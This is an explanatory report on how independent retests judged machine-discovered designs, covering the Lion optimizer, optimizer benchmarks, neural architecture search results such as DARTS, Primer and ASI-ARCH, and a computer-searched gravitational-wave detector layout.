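Two more statements updated the momentum in an odd way. One mixed the old average with the new gradient using the constant 0.899, and the other used 1.109, which overshoots. Combining them gives a single average that keeps 0.899 × 1.109, or about 99.7%, of its old value at each step. Lion keeps 99%, which is what the rounded constants 0.9 and 1.1 give. This shortens the span the average reflects from about 330 steps to roughly 100.

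The researchers removed the arcsine and another function that limited the size of the gradient because they saw no loss of quality in tests. Both functions affected the momentum, so the researchers could not use algebra to justify removing them. Lion is therefore not quite the program that the search selected, and a reviewer has to rely on tests of Lion itself.

Simplifying Lion further did reduce its accuracy. In an ablation, which removes one part of a design and measures again, the researchers made Lion use the same average for choosing the step and for storing the momentum. On an image-recognition network with 87 million parameters, this version reached 79.5% accuracy with the constant 0.9 and 79.9% with 0.99, compared with 80.8% for the original Lion and 80.1% for AdamW. Having two constants turned out to matter, although it had looked like an accident of evolution.

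### What Google claimed for Lion

On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, Lion improved the accuracy of some networks by up to 2 percentage points. When pre-training on a huge private set of images, it matched AdamW's quality with as little as a fifth of the computing. For one image generator, AdamW needed 2.3 times as many steps to reach the same quality. Chen, Liang and colleagues reported that Lion trained language models 1.5 to 2 times faster on two fairly small collections of text, with the largest speedup for a network of 731 million parameters.

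Lion also saves memory because it stores one running average instead of two. At two bytes per number, this saves 15 gigabytes for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Each training step was also 2 to 15% faster. Google later used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

The researchers reported where Lion's advantage over AdamW shrank. The 87-million-parameter network gained 2 points in ordinary training but only 0.65 when they artificially varied the training images, a common way to improve accuracy. An older type of image network hardly benefited. AdamW did best with batches of 256 images and Lion with 4,096, and the researchers warned that Lion probably had no advantage with batches smaller than 64.

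The most important exception was large language models. The team trained models with 1.1, 2.1 and 7.5 billion parameters on a far larger collection of text, using either Lion or Adafactor, an optimizer that needs less memory than AdamW, and saw no difference in how well the models predicted the text. The models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on a set of language tasks, but the researchers considered prediction arguably the more reliable measure. They suggested that optimizers differ less when the dataset is large and high-quality.

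### Who tunes the baseline

An optimizer's results depend heavily on its settings, such as the learning rate and weight decay. Chen, Liang and colleagues tuned these two settings for both Lion and AdamW. Even so, *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) points out that people who develop an optimizer know it better than they know its competitors and may tune it more successfully. The developers of another optimizer, Sophia, compared it with Lion and AdamW on a language model with 355 million parameters. Sophia performed best, followed by AdamW and then, slightly behind it, Lion.

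Outsiders can reduce this bias by tuning every optimizer the same way. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, did this for 11 optimizers, including AdamW, Lion and Sophia. They started from settings close to those each optimizer's developers had used, varied one setting at a time and kept a change if it reduced the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no further change helped. They tuned the optimizers on language models of 130 to 520 million parameters, then used the results to predict good settings for a few optimizers at 1.2 billion.

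Tuning AdamW made more difference than switching to any of the new optimizers. Many earlier papers had used AdamW with settings copied from the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer with no advantage could therefore have looked twice as fast if its developers tuned it well but kept the copied settings for AdamW. Several papers had claimed that their optimizers were about twice as fast, but after equal tuning, none was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

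Speed here is measured by how much text the model needs to reach a given loss. If AdamW needs 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and another optimizer needs 5 billion, the speedup is 1.2. By this measure, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as the models grew. Google had seen the opposite trend on its two small collections of text.

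The best setting for weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so using either value for both would have made the test unfair to one of them. Wen and colleagues also warn against comparing optimizers before training ends, because training programs usually reduce the learning rate towards the end and the ranking can change several times as they do.

Flaws in the training software can undermine even careful tuning. Sophia's developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

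### When Lion wins and when it loses

In a separate comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models using about 30,000 GPU hours. They varied the batch size and training length, which helps explain why earlier papers disagreed about Lion.

On a model with 124 million parameters, batches of 16,000 tokens were too small for Lion because the gradients were noisy, and Lion's sign operation turns even a weak, noisy signal into a full step. With batches of 131,000 tokens, Lion beat AdamW in short runs but fell behind in long ones. When the researchers doubled that batch size, Lion kept up with AdamW even in a long run.

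The length of warmup could also reverse the result. Training normally begins with this phase, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. With batches of 131,000 tokens, Lion lost to AdamW in the long run when warmup lasted 2,000 steps, but won when it lasted 8,000 or 32,000. At 720 million parameters, however, Lion did poorly compared with AdamW despite batches of a million tokens and a newly tuned learning rate.

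Lion can match a well-tuned AdamW on small language models and occasionally beat it, but neither Semenov and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues found the large speedups reported in Google's paper. Their agreement carries some weight because the two teams used different data, hardware and tuning methods. Both tested Lion only on language models with fewer than a billion parameters, so they did not test Google's claims about images. Lion saves memory whatever the benchmark, and for someone short of memory that may be worth a 5% slowdown.

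Retests can also be unfair to a new optimizer. *PowerStep* (2026) compared Lion with AdamW on two language models, the larger with 8 billion parameters. Lion came close to AdamW on both models at the lower learning rate its developers recommend, but became unstable at AdamW's learning rate. A reviewer who replaced AdamW with Lion without changing the settings would have rejected an optimizer that works.

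A later search gives some independent support for sign-based updates. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that evolution again produced an optimizer that uses the sign, combined with parts of Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. But the search scored each candidate after only 500 training steps. Semenov and colleagues found that Lion can beat AdamW in short runs and lose to it in long ones, so searches with short proxy tasks may favour sign-based updates.

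### Why newer retests still disagree

Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024, showed larger gains on the same benchmarks. It treats the parameters of each layer as a matrix and adjusts the update to be about equally strong in every direction. Wen and colleagues measured speedups of up to 1.4 times for Muon and similar methods on their smallest models, but only 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion parameters. They predicted from this trend that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

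That prediction may have been too pessimistic. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens at the chip company Nvidia. Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW and remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse. The researchers had modified SOAP to work at this scale, so their familiarity with it may have given it an advantage, but they also matched the size of the optimizers' steps to make the learning rates comparable.

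Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon lower than Wen and colleagues did. Wen's team attributes the difference largely to batch size, because Semenov's team did most of its tuning with much smaller batches. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), which tuned a version of Lion separately for several batch sizes, also links optimizer rankings to batch size.

Which optimizer wins can also depend on what the test holds equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained pairs of networks from the same starting values, one with Muon and one with AdamW. After the same amount of data, Muon won all 20 comparisons of test loss. After the same amount of time, Muon won on images but AdamW won on language, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. Better software could reverse that result, since Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced the overhead of such methods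 to less than 10%.

Muon also needed more careful tuning. With a setting picked at random from those tested, the expected result over the course of training was 13.7% worse than the best result for Muon and 7.5% worse than the best for AdamW. A laboratory that can do many trial runs may therefore prefer Muon, while one that can do only a single run may get better results with AdamW.

### The retest of VeLO

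In an earlier Google project, *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to remove tuning altogether by training a neural network to act as an optimizer. The network takes in gradients, running averages and other information about the training so far, and outputs the change to each parameter. Google trained it on thousands of small tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months. Lion's search took about 100 TPU-months, though the chips may not be comparable.

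Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO had no settings to tune. It was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on half of their test tasks, and over 16 times as fast on more than 14% of them. If these gains had held up elsewhere, the compute saved on later projects could have made up for the huge amount used to train VeLO.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four tasks from an independent benchmark. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers, which they left at their default settings. After a fixed number of steps, the training losses for VeLO and three of the others were as follows, with lower numbers better:

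| Optimizer | Advertising clicks | MRI scans | Photographs | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.1225 | 0.2702 | 0.0470 | 0.0165 |
| NAdam | 0.1239 | 0.2692 | 0.0571 | 0.0173 |
| NAdamW | 0.1220 | 0.2750 | 0.0470 | 0.0197 |
| VeLO | 0.1229 | 0.2804 | 0.1046 | 0.0153 |

VeLO beat the other optimizers only on molecules. It did have the lowest loss on new photographs, despite doing badly on the training photographs, but it was not consistently better or faster. The comparison favored VeLO, because tuning could only have improved the other optimizers.

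VeLO also turned out to have a setting that affected its results. Users must specify the number of training steps in advance, and a smaller number is meant to make training finish sooner. Rezk and colleagues used either the number of steps that would fit in the full time allowed or 75% of that number. With the smaller number, VeLO reached the training target for advertising clicks but missed the one for molecules, and with the larger number the results were reversed.

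The original evaluation compared VeLO only with Adam on this benchmark, and most of the evidence came from Google's own tasks, which were more like the ones VeLO was trained on. Four tasks are too few to show how well VeLO works in general, but the results cast doubt on the claim that it works well everywhere without tuning.

### The problem that Lion solves

VeLO's behaviour depends on the parameters of a neural network, so a reviewer has no short rule to analyse. Lion's rule fits on three lines, but in February 2023 nobody had shown that it reliably minimises any objective. In October that year, Chen, Liu and colleagues proved in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion searches for a low loss while keeping every parameter between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay.

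The limit follows from the update rule. At each step, Lion subtracts η(sign(c) + λw) from the parameter. If λ is 10, the limit is 0.1. For a parameter at 0.3, λw is 3, and adding the sign gives 2 or 4. Both are positive, so the parameter shrinks whatever the gradient is. At 0.05, λw is 0.5 and the sum is −0.5 or 1.5, so the direction depends on the gradient. At 0.1, the sum is 0 or 2, so the parameter can stay or shrink but can't grow.

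Inside the limits, the loss can still rise for a while, because momentum may carry a parameter past its best value. To show that Lion makes progress, the researchers had to find another quantity that never rises, known as a Lyapunov function. Working backwards from known inequalities, with some guesswork, they arrived at the loss plus a constant times the sum of |m| − λwm over all parameters, where m is the momentum, with its sign chosen to point towards lower loss. Because λw is between −1 and 1, no term in the sum can be negative. Similarly, a pendulum with friction loses energy even while it swings upwards.

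Experiments can check the theory's predictions. In one example with two parameters, the loss is (x − 1.5)² + y², which is lowest when x is 1.5 and y is 0. With a weight decay of 0.5, the limit is 2, so Lion can reach that minimum. With a weight decay of 1.5, the limit is about 0.67, so the lowest loss Lion can reach is 0.69, at x = 0.67.

The researchers also trained a network on small photographs with a weight decay of 10, and within about 200 steps all its parameters were between −0.1 and 0.1. In other runs, increasing the weight decay made training converge faster, but above about 0.56 the final training loss began to rise, as the theory predicts when the limits exclude the best solution.

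This changes how a user should choose the weight decay. Google's team had used a value of 10 for one image network, which kept every parameter within 0.1 of zero. For its largest language model, the team had used 0.01, and the resulting limit of 100 was probably too wide to matter. Someone who copies a value from AdamW may impose a limit without realising it. Repeated benchmarks could have found good values but would not have shown why the final loss suddenly starts to rise.

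The proof's main theorem describes an idealised version of Lion with infinitely small steps and exact gradients, and a separate analysis covers steps of ordinary size. Neither shows that Lion is fast or that it will beat AdamW on a particular model.

The theory developed to explain Lion, a machine-found optimizer, also applies to other optimizers. Chen, Liu and colleagues showed that replacing the sign function with other functions gives a family of optimizers, each with its own kind of limit. In 2025, *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* showed that Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that outperformed Lion, belongs to this family when used with weight decay. It limits how much each layer's matrix can stretch any input, while Lion limits each parameter separately.

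## Retesting neural network architectures found by search

A neural network's architecture determines which calculations it performs, in what order, and which results feed into later steps. Architecture search looks for good architectures automatically. As with optimizers, the winning score is usually too high, and small proxy tasks can mislead. Reviewers of architectures must also consider that a network can do very well for reasons that have little to do with the search that found it.

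### Where the credit belongs

An architecture search has three parts. The search space is the set of networks the search may consider, the search method determines which of them to try, and the training recipe is how researchers train the chosen network. The recipe includes the length of training, the optimizer's settings and tricks such as hiding part of each training image. People design the search space and the recipe, and either can improve a result even if the search method is useless.

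Many searches for image networks design only a small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it to build the full network. In the search space used by DARTS, a popular method published in 2019, each step in a cell takes two earlier results and applies an operation to each. The operation might be a convolution, which combines neighbouring pixels using learned numbers, or pooling, which summarises them with an average or a maximum. Experts chose these operations and the overall layout because they already worked well.

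Suppose a new search produces a network with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for an older search. If a random network from the new search space reaches 97.3% with the new training recipe, the search method has contributed about 0.1 points. The other 0.7 points come from the search space and the training recipe. Without the random network's result, a reader would probably credit the search method with the full 0.8 points.

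### Random networks as a baseline

Early papers included only a few random networks. The developers of ENAS, another leading method, trained one, and the developers of DARTS trained eight for a text task and 24 for an image task. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing as DARTS. They trained many random networks briefly, continued with the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated this. This early stopping let them try more than 300 networks for text and 700 for images.

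They also combined random search with weight sharing, which ENAS and DARTS use. All candidates take their parameters from one large network, so the search doesn't have to train each from scratch. The text results below are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next word. The image results are error rates on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Lower is better for both.

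| Method | Text perplexity | Average image error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as DARTS's developers ran it | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Most of DARTS's apparent advantage over random search disappeared, and the remaining differences are uncertain. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their best text search with new random seeds, the result changed from 55.5 to 56.5, which is more than the gap between any two of the last four methods in the table.

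Short training runs made the ranking even less reliable. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times on images and trained the four resulting networks from scratch. The network ranked first after 100 passes through the data was last after 600. They also found that none of 12 search papers from major conferences gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly, because each left out code, random seeds or tuning details.

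Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each pairing of method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random networks from the same space and trained all 16 with the same recipe. The searched networks were less accurate on average than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Only one method, P-DARTS, beat the random average on all five datasets, by 0.2 to 1.2%. This baseline is easy to beat because it is the average random network, not the best of several.

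Yang and colleagues found that the training recipe affected accuracy far more than the search method did. They trained eight random networks from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10 with different recipes, and average accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between the simplest recipe and the most elaborate. The largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record at the time.

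The researchers then trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space with its usual training procedure. All of them reached between 96.18% and 97.56% accuracy. Replacing the operations with a deliberately worse set lowered average accuracy by only 0.18 points, so the hand-designed layout accounted for most of the performance. Because the range is so narrow, chance can easily change the ranking. When the researchers trained 32 networks twice with different random seeds, about a quarter of all pairs switched order.

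A search method can't do much better than random selection in a space where nearly every network is good. These results therefore don't prove that architecture search is useless. Yang and colleagues called for wider spaces that include bad networks too. A reviewer can measure how wide a space is by training a few random networks from it.

### Searches that favour fast learners

DARTS can also choose a network that is much worse than average. During the search, it adds up the outputs of all the possible operations for each connection, each multiplied by a weight. Gradient descent adjusts these weights along with the network's other parameters. At the end, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest weights and deletes the others. If a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged, has a weight of 0.45, a convolution 0.40 and pooling 0.15, DARTS keeps the skip connection. But the search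 measured only the mixture, and the network may perform badly without the other two operations.

*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) tested DARTS on four simplified search spaces and three image datasets. In three of the spaces, DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere. In the fourth, each connection could use either a convolution or an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in one cell, and the resulting networks had an average error of 6.95% on CIFAR-10.

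The problem did not show in the search's own score. In another space with only 81 possible networks, the researchers trained every network in advance to identify the best one. DARTS came close to it, then moved to worse networks after about 40 passes through the data, while the error of the mixed network stayed low. Random search with weight sharing ended with a better network than DARTS did.

Deleting all but the strongest operations is likely to do more damage if the loss rises steeply when the operation weights change slightly. Across 24 networks, the researchers found a correlation of 0.87 between this steepness and test error. They improved the results in all 12 settings by stopping the search when the steepness increased quickly. In the search space with noise, this reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 6.95% to 4.17%.

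DARTS probably selects skip connections because they make the mixed network learn faster. The survey *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023) describes a proof that more skip connections speed up the network's training, which leads DARTS to increase their weights. In *DARTS-* (2020), Chu, Wang and colleagues found that skip connections could recover and dominate even from a poor start. They added a separate skip connection alongside all the candidates during the search, so that the candidate skip connection no longer had this advantage.

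A preference for architectures that learn quickly also explains why different search methods find similar cells. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, compared the cells found by DARTS, ENAS and three other methods. All were wide and shallow, meaning that most steps took their input directly from the start of the cell. In a cell with four steps, the longest route from input to output has two connections if every step does this and five if the steps form a chain.

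The methods' agreement on wide, shallow cells may reflect how fast these cells learn rather than how accurate they are, because all the methods judged candidates before they had finished training. When Shu and colleagues rewired the cells at random and trained the variants, the original cells learned fastest and most steadily. Changing the operations but keeping the connections made almost no difference to learning speed. After full training, some random variants were more accurate than the originals for every method except AmoebaNet, an evolutionary search.

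The researchers then made all five cells as wide and shallow as their search spaces allowed. The error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, but rose for four on CIFAR-10 and for all five on a third set. The agreement between searches was therefore not good evidence that wide, shallow cells give the highest accuracy, though they are a sensible choice for fast, stable training.

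### Swish

Some discoveries have held up much better, including Swish, an activation function that researchers at Google found by search. Neural networks apply activation functions between layers, because without them a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The usual choice was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) looked for alternatives by combining simple functions such as sines, squares and exponentials. They tried every combination when the search space was small and used reinforcement learning when it was large, with around a trillion possibilities.

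Swish multiplies its input x by sigmoid(βx), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and β is a constant or a learned number. With β = 1, Swish turns 2 into 1.76, −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03. Unlike ReLU, it is smooth and gives negative outputs for negative inputs.

The search used a small image network, so the researchers retested eight of the best activation functions on three larger ones, taking the median of five runs. One unusual candidate, cos(x) − x, scored 1 percentage point higher than ReLU on one network but 1.9 points lower on another. A more complicated function scored 8.7 points lower than ReLU on one network. Only Swish and one other function matched or beat ReLU on all three networks with both sets of photographs.

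Swish then beat ReLU on all nine models in a wider comparison, which included translation as well as images. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with Swish raised the accuracy of two networks by 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points. The researchers pointed out that a year of work on one family of networks had raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

With β = 1, Swish is identical to a function that other researchers had already proposed for reinforcement learning. Only the adjustable β was new, and it improved some models but not the three CIFAR-10 networks. Still, the search showed that a little-known function was useful far beyond its original purpose.

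Many language models now use Swish inside a unit called SwiGLU, which calculates two numbers from its input, applies Swish to one and multiplies the result by the other. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat SwiGLU as part of the standard design and list Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and Mistral's models among the models that follow it. This wide use by competing developers is stronger evidence for Swish than the original tests, although people designed the unit around it.

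### Primer and the changes that don't carry over

SwiGLU is part of the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A Transformer alternates between attention layers, in which each word draws information from other words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used evolutionary search to improve the Transformer. The search tried about 25,000 programs built from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, then retrained the top 100 to choose a winner.

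The search space was much wider than the one DARTS used. In this space, 78% of random programs the same length as a Transformer became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Finding a good program was therefore an achievement, although the researchers had started the search with a population of Transformer copies.

Each candidate had a fixed amount of training time, so a change that slowed down each step had to make up for it by learning more per step. Two such changes accounted for most of Primer's advantage:

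- The feed-forward layers square the output of ReLU, so 3 becomes 9 and −3 still becomes 0.
- The attention layers mix some of the numbers for each word with those for the two words before it.

The researchers tested the other changes by ablation and dropped several. Multiplying some values by −1.12 made no difference. Sharing certain parameters within the attention layers generally made the model worse, even though the winning program did this. A wider feed-forward layer helped greatly in models with about 35 million parameters, the size used in the search, but less in larger ones. The version So and colleagues recommended has only the two main changes, which others could easily add to their own models.

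The researchers then tested Primer in three codebases for training models, using each one's default settings, which people had chosen for ordinary Transformers. At 500 million parameters, Primer matched the original version of Google's T5 model with 4.2 times less computing. At 1.9 billion, it needed a third as much computing as an ordinary Transformer.

Testing in several codebases matters because most proposed changes to the Transformer, including those designed by people, fail this test. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues retested more than 40 of them, using the same software and training recipe for all. By Zhao and colleagues' count, only about five gave a meaningful improvement. Narang and colleagues suggested that many changes might depend on details of the software or task their inventors used. Poor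 tuning could also explain the failures, but when they tried 25 settings for one change, 23 did worse than the baseline.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes, on models with 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the baseline three times to see how much its results varied by chance. Six changes appeared to help, but only two still did after the researchers corrected for the chance that some of the 19 would look good by luck. One of those two then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

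Squared ReLU was among the six, this time compared with SwiGLU, a stronger baseline than the plain ReLU in the original T5. It raised average accuracy on 12 language tests from 48.3% to 48.8%, too small a gain to pass the correction, and from 49.9% to 50.8% in the larger model. Zhao and colleagues trained the squared-ReLU model only once at each size. They also used the same recipe for every change, though some might have done better with a different one. The gain is probably real but modest, and the study didn't test Primer's change to the attention layers.

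The study also found that replacing the usual attention formula with a simpler one increased the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy on the language tests by 16 percentage points. A search that scored candidates only by loss could easily miss such a drop.

### ASI-ARCH and its 106 architectures

In July 2025, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* reported that the system ASI-ARCH had found 106 "state-of-the-art" architectures in 1,773 experiments. Language models proposed each design, wrote the code, ran the training and analysed the results. The paper compared the discoveries to AlphaGo's move 37.

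All the designs use linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. Linear attention keeps a running memory of limited size, so the work only doubles. The main baseline was DeltaNet, a hand-designed network of this kind.

Readers soon asked whether results from such small models would carry over to large ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, called the paper's tone "pure hype" but its engineering real. It described the system as a "very fast, very expensive grad-student simulator" and predicted that some of the designs would be duds.

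*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, drops AlphaGo from the title and counts 105 "state-of-the-art" architectures. It shows how much that label depends on the test. ASI-ARCH first trained models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the 1,773 designs beat DeltaNet and passed the system's other filters. Beating the baseline is weak evidence that a design is special when three-quarters of the candidates do it. The researchers retrained about 150 designs with 340 million parameters and gave 105 of them the label based on their results at that size.

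Only five designs went on to a test with 1.3 billion parameters. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Architecture | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

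Xu and colleagues' five designs average only 0.22 points above Mamba2, the strongest hand-designed competitor. Xu and colleagues emphasise their best design, which gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did, but this compares the best of five designs with a single one. The five designs also gained 0.77 points over DeltaNet on the tests used in the search but only 0.29 on the new ones, so part of the gain may be overfitting.

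Differences of this size may also be noise. Gated DeltaNet, a later version of DeltaNet, scored almost a point higher than DeltaNet at 340 million parameters but 0.58 points lower at 1.3 billion. Most of that drop came from one test of yes-or-no questions, on which Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points lower. The revised paper doesn't report repeated training runs at this model size, which would show how much such scores vary.

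The new designs also trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, took nearly twice as long to read a text and needed 42 to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text. If every model had instead had the same training time, as in Primer's search, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48% more text than the new designs.

In the revision, the researchers reran the search twice with another language model, and the best scores differed by only 3.4%. They also compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general program-search system, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH produced a usable design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. These tests support the claim that the search works reliably, but they used models with 20 million parameters, so they don't address the criticism about scale.

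ASI-ARCH also guarded against a form of reward hacking in which a faulty design gives a language model access to the next word while it is learning to predict that word. It discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below the baseline's. For the larger models, it changed later words in a text and checked that the network's calculations for earlier words stayed the same.

The comparison with AlphaGo's move 37 is harder to defend, because the best designs mostly rearranged familiar parts. This can be good engineering, but it isn't surprising in the way that move was. Some of the best designs were so similar that they had the same name. Xu and colleagues also used a language model to sort the ideas behind each design by origin. Among the 105 successful designs, it attributed 48.6% of the ideas to published research, 44.8% to the system's earlier experiments and only 6.6% to original thinking.

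*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports 105 architectures from the same number of rounds, so it should not count as a second, independent success.

### Newer searches with language models

More recent projects have chosen stronger baselines. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a search that evaluated 63 candidates and compared the winner with three newer hand-designed networks. The winner adds a second, simpler memory to one of those three networks. The simple memory stores information that is useful for every word, and the main memory learns whatever the simple one gets wrong. The developers retrained all four networks with about 1.3 billion parameters and report that the new design was still effective. Outside researchers have not yet retested it as they did Lion.

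Random search also remains competitive. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model proposes complete networks, and a conventional search then recombines their parts. Evolution and random search recombined them about equally well, each doing better on three of six tasks. The choice of search space mattered much more. On one task, random search reached an error of 0.46% after 160 attempts in the new space, compared with 12.99% after 1,000 attempts in an older, more general one. The language model may therefore be most useful for supplying good parts.

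The training recipe can still make a new result hard to interpret. In *EvoTreeNAD*, Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026) used language models to build image networks without a starting design or a fixed search space. They report an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10, better than the earlier searches they compared it with. But in 2019, the best of Yang and colleagues' eight random networks had an error of 1.85% when trained with the most elaborate recipe. The two networks differ in size and training, so this doesn't show that the new search failed. Measuring how much the search contributed would require training both networks with the same recipe.

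## Explaining a design that experts cannot at first follow

A retest shows how well a design performs under the conditions the reviewer chose. To judge how it will behave elsewhere, or to improve it, the reviewer usually needs some idea of why it works. People tend to work this out in stages. They simplify the design, remove parts and measure again, look for features that several good designs share, and compare what is left with known theory. They can then use the explanation to predict something they haven't yet measured. Specialists did much of this for the Lion optimizer, although the theory appeared eight months after the optimizer.

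### Gravitational-wave detectors

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors in the United States, built to detect tiny ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. Each detector splits laser light between two four-kilometre arms at right angles and recombines it. A passing ripple changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters how the returning beams combine.

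In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a computer search to look for better detector layouts. They started from a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Every part has adjustable numbers, such as the share of light that a mirror lets through. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the search could add or remove parts just by changing numbers. The largest grid had 463 adjustable numbers. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, mostly to simulate detectors.

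The evaluator measured each detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, the search found useless designs that were sensitive only at the frequencies tested. A fast-oscillating function can similarly pass a test at separate points because the test doesn't check the values between them.

The baseline was Voyager, a proposed next-generation LIGO detector. The researchers tuned more than 50 of its settings for each frequency range, so a design that beat it needed a better layout as well as better settings. The designs that did so fall into four groups:

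| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs | Largest gain over original Voyager | Largest gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 7 | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Early black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Merged neutron stars | 800–3,000 | 39 | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

Tuning the baseline made a large difference, especially at low frequencies. The average gains are smaller than the largest ones, and for supernovae the best design was on average 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager.

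Rana Adhikari led LIGO's detector optimization team in the mid-2000s. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, he recalls that the search's first results looked like "alien things" and had no symmetry or beauty. He says that even after the team cleaned them up, he would have called such a design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The team then spent months working out what the search had found.

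### Removing parts and switching off physics

The team's software simplified each design by making one mirror or beam splitter as transparent or as reflective as the rules allowed, then simulating the detector again. If the sensitivity hardly changed, the software kept the simpler setting. This usually left only a few lasers and squeezers (devices that reduce one kind of quantum noise in light while increasing another).

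The researchers simplified the best designs further. For example, they replaced pairs of mirrors that only shifted the light's phase (the timing of its waves) with single mirrors, then optimized the remaining settings again. For the neutron-star design, they accepted half the original sensitivity for a simpler layout. As with Lion, the design they could explain was therefore not quite the one the search had selected.

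The researchers could also switch off a physical effect in the simulator. Light pushes on the mirrors it hits, and the supernova design contains two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams and move easily. By changing one setting, they made every mirror infinitely heavy so that none could move, which no laboratory could do. Comparing the two versions showed that the movement makes the signal about 1,000 times stronger and adds only a little noise.

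Most of the designs they examined shared an odd feature, a separate laser for each arm. In LIGO, a beam splitter at the corner of the L divides the light from a single laser between the arms. When Krenn and colleagues replaced this part of the general-use design with Voyager's version, the detector responded to gravitational waves in the same way, so the separate lasers do not seem to explain that design's success. They do have practical advantages, since the arrangement needs two 36-watt lasers rather than one of 152 watts and leaves operators one less thing to control. It also resembles an old proposal by the physicist Ronald Drever.

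### The three-kilometre ring

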